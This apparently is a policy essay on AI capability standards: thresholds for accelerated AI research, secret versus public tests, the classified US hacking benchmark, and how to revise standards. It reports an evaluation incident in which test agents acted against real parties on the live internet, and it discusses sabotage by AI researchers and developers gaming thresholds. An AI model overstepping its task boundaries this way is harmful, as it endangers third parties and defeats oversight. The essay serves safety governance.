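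The observed pace of progress is the measure closest to the danger, but it takes time to measure. Suppose a developer's models normally gain 14 points a year on a capability index, and each score is accurate to within 3 points at 95 per cent confidence. The difference between two scores is then accurate to within 4.2 points. Over three months, normal progress is 3.5 points and double progress is 7. A measured gain of 3.5 points has an interval that reaches 7.7, so the assessor could not rule out a doubling even if nothing had changed. Over six months, normal progress is 7 points and double progress is 14. A measured gain of 7 points has an interval that reaches 11.2, so the assessor could rule out a doubling.

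The committee can use tests and finished tasks for the alarm, where speed matters most, and observed pace for the threshold.

### The draft clause

The numbers below are proposals, and the safeguards themselves belong in a separate clause.

> 1. *Definition.* A developer meets this threshold when the best AI system its research staff use improves at least twice as fast as the baseline over six months. The developer may subtract any gain it can show came from more computing power or more staff.
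> 2. *Baseline.* The baseline is the fastest pace the developer kept up over three successive generations of models that its staff began using before 2026. A developer without three such generations uses the average of other developers' baselines.
> 3. *Measures.* Every three months, the assessor tests the best system the research staff use, released or not, with refusals removed. It runs the listed capability tests to measure pace. It also runs the listed research tasks without revealing how it will score them, and may spend as much on each attempt as a human expert's attempt costs. It then checks a random sample of 200 tasks that staff gave to AI and that would take a person four to eight hours.
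> 4. *Alarm level.* A system reaches the alarm level if either the 95 per cent interval for its compute multiplier on the research tasks reaches 1, the level of the best human expert, or AI finishes at least half of the sampled tasks without human help. The developer must then prepare the safeguards, and the assessor must repeat the tests every month.
> 5. *Unclear evidence.* The developer must treat the threshold as met if the 95 per cent interval for the pace includes twice the baseline, or if the developer does not give the assessor enough access to measure the pace. This lasts until the whole interval is below twice the baseline in two quarterly results in a row.
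> 6. *Assessor.* The regulator appoints an organisation that has no financial interest in the developer and does not depend on AI companies for its income. The assessor publishes its findings within 30 days of each round of tests.
> 7. *Review.* The clause expires on 30 June 2027 unless the committee renews it.

The definition covers everything the research staff use because restricting one model can shift work to others. In August, after OpenAI restricted its Astra model, the computing power for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the lost computing power.

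The baseline ends in 2025 because agents had not yet taken over much of the work by then. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. A later baseline would include some of the speed-up that the clause is meant to detect.

The spending rule in the third part matters because AI attempts are cheap. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. More spending may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38 per cent for 53 per cent more money, although the interval included no gain. The assessor also needs model versions that don't refuse tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight.

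The published evidence would already have set off the alarm. Opus 5.0 scored 0.54 on the four tasks with hidden scoring, but the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.34, which includes 1. This score may understate the model's ability, because the experts it was compared with had been told how the scoring worked. The other alarm would probably not have gone off at OpenAI, where more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. A committee that adopted the clause today would therefore have to ask developers to start preparing safeguards at once.

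The rule on unclear evidence follows what OpenAI did in August, when it acted because it could not rule out a Critical capability in cybersecurity. The drawback is that, with the index described above, a developer making normal progress would still have to treat the threshold as met after about one measurement in ten. A gain of 11 points in six months, about 1.6 times the normal pace, would also trigger the rule.

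The independence rule is based on Anthropic's own conditions for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps govern it. It also guarantees a full outside review of a report only if it has itself judged the model to be over this threshold and has removed important information from the public version.

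The clause leaves out Anthropic's other trigger, the replacement of all research staff, because the only convincing test would be to run the research without them. A company where AI did all the research at the normal pace would therefore not meet the threshold. The committee would need a separate rule for such a company, since its staff might not understand the work well enough to notice sabotage.

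The weakest point is the unknown length of time between the alarm and the threshold. For the intrusion test, both levels are on the same scale of hours, so the committee can work out how many months apart they are. Here the alarm depends on performance at research tasks and the threshold on the pace of progress, and nobody knows how the first affects the second. A system that beats the best expert at choosing experiments might double the pace within three months, or limited computing power and slow human decisions might delay the doubling for three years. If it takes three months, the developer will not finish safeguards that need six, and the six-month measurement of pace will confirm the problem only after a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace.

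## Who holds the tests, who decides, and when the standard is revised

The draft clause for AI research relies on an outside assessor who hides the scoring method from the developer. It does not specify who keeps the tasks between tests, how much of them the public may see, or who replaces them once they become too easy. A test loses its value if developers train on it, and people have little reason to trust a test that no outsider can check.

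### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

Publishing a test lets other laboratories repeat it and find mistakes. The Princeton researchers found the wrong answers in τ-bench only because they could read its answer key. Publication also lets developers see what they will have to show.

But once the tasks are public, they can end up in a model's training data, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Some tests are also dangerous to publish. Tasks that test whether a model could help make a weapon show which steps are difficult, and the answer key explains how to do them. Buckley (2024) reports in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) decided early to keep its detailed methods and results private to prevent manipulation.

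Examination boards deal with a similar conflict by publishing the syllabus, the marking rules and past papers while keeping the next paper secret. A standards committee can publish the definition of the capability, the scoring rules, some sample tasks and the scores of skilled people, and keep the remaining tasks private. The organisation that holds the private tasks can publish a hash of the set, the short fingerprint described earlier, before testing starts. When it later releases the old tasks, anyone can recompute the hash and check that nobody swapped tasks after seeing the results.

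The committee can also use the published samples to check whether a model has trained on them. Suppose it writes 400 short hacking tasks and publishes half, chosen at random. A model solves 70 per cent of the public tasks and 50 per cent of the private ones. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 29 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 40 tasks of each kind, the interval would run from −1 to 41 points, and the committee could not rule out chance. This check works for short tasks, but not for whole copied networks, which are too expensive to build by the hundred.

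A sealed test environment gives stronger protection. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a programme of this kind that NIST started in July 2026. Organisations give NIST suitable data, and developers volunteer their models. NIST then runs the models on data the developers have not seen, and publishes the task specifications and results. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet provide evidence that the method works for dangerous capabilities.

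Those capabilities would make the arrangement harder. Developers guard the weights of their best models closely and may refuse to copy them to a government computer. If testers instead reach the model over the internet, the developer's machines receive every task and can record it. A task then stays fully private only until its first use, unless the testers can verify that the developer keeps no copy.

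To limit the damage, the intrusion committee could replace a quarter of its 40 networks every three months and publish the retired ones, so that outsiders can check old results after a delay. At an assumed $50,000 each, the 40 new networks needed each year would cost $2 million, a fifth of the US centre's annual budget.

### The classified benchmark in the United States

The US government has classified its test of AI models' hacking ability. The Trump administration had earlier dropped security reviews of these models because it considered the reviews too burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding serious software flaws to release publicly.

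President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes its call for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that three agencies had 60 days to build the process and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

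The order invites developers of covered models to give the government up to 30 days of access before anyone else gets the model. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then receive it before the public to strengthen their defences. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

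The agencies finished the voluntary tests on time, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes no details of them, only an official's statement that talks on the next steps were under way. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). One allegation was that the framework could hide corruption.

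The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders could not find out which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last point could determine what the British institute, AISI, can test. AISI has no legal power to demand models and depends on the goodwill of developers, most of them American, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

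The case for secrecy rests on national security. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a realistic hacking test involves both. Its tasks may include security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and its results would show other governments how well American models can attack. If the government published the threshold, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

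These are good reasons for hiding the tasks and most of the results. They are weaker reasons for hiding the threshold, because a developer that does not know the threshold cannot prepare safeguards for it. They hardly apply to the definition of the capability, the scoring rules, or how many positive controls the test detected. An attacker would gain little from this information, while an outside expert could use it to judge whether the test is any good.

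The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA also has a stake in the decision, since it breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and might want early access to a model that is good at this.

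The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. The choice of trusted partners also has no public criteria, and the federation wants NIST to publish some.

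Outside assessors would add time to a 30-day window, but they could find technical errors without making the tasks public. They would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and includes the NSA. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors also had to publish a short unclassified report on the test's sensitivity and false alarms.

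### When the test itself is dangerous

Whoever holds a test of hacking ability also has to run it safely. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which colleagues were testing AI agents against simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI has found no evidence that it caused real-world harm.

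The setup followed the usual advice on elicitation. AISI had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. But it had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation, so general security monitoring raised the alarm afterwards. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions had also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits.

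AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them. Staff now have to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls restrict what agents can reach. Live monitoring of each evaluation can flag or block actions outside the task. Evaluators also have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. They have to limit in advance what it could do and check that the intended solution works.

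AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made these changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. In August, it had also said that it would audit past evaluations and intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

The new controls may make the test less sensitive, because an agent that cannot download the tool it needs may fail a task that a real attacker would complete. The committee can check for this by having penetration testers work under the same restrictions. If the testers no longer reach the marked file, the laboratory can add the missing tools to a local library without giving the agent full internet access.

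A laboratory cannot rely on a clean record to judge its containment. If each run had an independent 8 per cent chance of an incident, roughly the share in AISI's evaluation, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of 20 runs without one. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A standard should therefore require laboratories to review their containment whenever a new model scores clearly higher than the last one they tested.

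### The pace of formal standards

AISI took about nine weeks to change its rules and resume most of its work. An ISO standard takes longer. It normally goes through a proposal, a working draft, a committee draft, an enquiry among all national members, a final vote and publication. The enquiry vote alone lasts 12 weeks, and the final vote, when the rules require one, lasts another 8. In those 20 weeks, the time horizon of the best AI models would grow by a factor of nearly 2.5 at the latest rate METR measured.

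ISO has to review a published standard at least every five years and a technical specification every three. In three years, time horizons would double ten times at the latest rate, or five times at the slower rate of 2019 to 2025. Even if progress slows considerably, a task set revised only at its scheduled review will be far too easy by then.

Schedules for writing standards can slip, as they did for the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by April 2025. They missed the date, and in October 2025 they agreed to let some drafts skip the final vote so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Those standards cover things like risk management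 and data quality in systems that companies already sell, such as those for hiring or lending. Delegates would probably need longer to agree on a standard for a capability that no system has shown.

### A workable revision scheme

ISO already has a way to update part of a standard quickly. For its currency code standard, it appoints a maintenance agency to keep the list of codes. When a country introduces a new currency, the agency adds a code, and no committee has to revise the rules for the format of codes.

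A capability standard could use the same arrangement, with a stable core and annexes that a smaller group can replace. The table applies it to the intrusion test, with proposed periods.

| Part | Contents | Who may change it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Definition of intrusion, scoring rules, what laboratories must report, formula for the alarm level | The full committee, by its usual vote | 3 years |
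| Task annex | Networks, tools, computing budgets, containment rules | A maintenance group of testers who do not work for AI developers | 6 months |
| Threshold annex | Danger level, latest doubling time, resulting alarm level | The regulator, with published reasons | 6 months |

How long the task annex stays useful depends on how much harder its tasks are than those current systems can do. If the hardest tasks take people 160 hours, the best systems will reach that level in about seven months at the most recent rate of progress. If the maintenance group needs four months to build new networks, it has to start within three months of issuing the old ones. It should also carry over about a third of the tasks at each revision so that it can compare scores from the old and new sets.

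Some events should force a review before the expiry date:

- The best system succeeds on more than 80 per cent of the private tasks.
- The test fails to detect a positive control.
- A system with a low score carries out a real intrusion.
- Private tasks leak, or a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones.
- The doubling time falls by a third or more.
- A test causes an incident outside the laboratory.

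Any of these should start the review automatically, because a committee may take months to vote on whether to hold one. The maintenance group could then have 30 days to repair the test or explain publicly why it needs no repair. Until it does, developers would have to report low scores as inconclusive.

The expiry date needs a similar rule. An expired test should no longer support a claim that a system is safe, but the duty to apply safeguards should continue. Developers would then want the committee to finish the renewal on time. If the whole standard lapsed instead, a developer that disliked it could benefit by delaying the renewal.

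The scheme has drawbacks. Developers would have to prepare for tests that change twice a year, and a tired committee might renew an annex without reviewing it. To prevent that, the maintenance group should have to run new positive controls before each renewal. Quick revisions could also weaken the standard. Changes that lower the threshold or make the test harder to evade could therefore take effect at once, while any change that relaxes the standard would wait for three months of public comment.

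### From company practice to formal standards

Most of the methods for such an annex will come from organisations that already test models. In the autumn of 2026, AISI and OpenAI both proposed making their working practice more formal.

On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices it considers most urgent for developers. AISI wants to develop them with industry and other technical authorities so that they can later inform formal technical standards. It does not seek to make them mandatory.

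OpenAI's proposals go further in asking for law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Lehane also wants the leading companies to begin writing voluntary standards at once, starting with how they monitor their models. These standards would supplement the legal requirements.

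Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements, shared rules for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible. It came out just before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the United Nations (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). A week after that, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases, the structured arguments that OpenAI thinks developers should have to write before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

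The company also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to translate international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing layer between a general standard and an assessment. The foundation could be useful for capability tests, since a requirement to "evaluate the model" is vague until someone specifies the tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

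Starting from working practice avoids the mistake of the OSI committee, which designed a system before anyone had built one. Companies also hold much of the expertise. California's SB 53 reflects this, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that Ziosi helped write. The law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

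Companies may end up writing the tests they have to pass. OpenAI takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and it helped found both Appia and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes shared methods. Lehane himself writes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". A company's influence can distort a standard even when the company acts in good faith. If developers usually spend $100 on each attempt at a hacking task, a standard based on their practice will probably set the budget at $100, even if the attackers in the threat profile could spend far more.

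Common practice can also be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes itself as a snapshot of current practices, which may include bad ones. AISI noted that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in evaluations of leading models. A committee that standardized common practice in June 2026 would have approved these settings, which failed in July.

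Companies should therefore propose tasks and elicitation methods, because they know their models best, but they should not choose the private tasks, hold them or set the threshold. Those jobs should go to an organisation with its own budget and a legal right to test. If the organisation depends on developers giving access voluntarily, as AISI does, a developer that expects a bad result can withhold its model.
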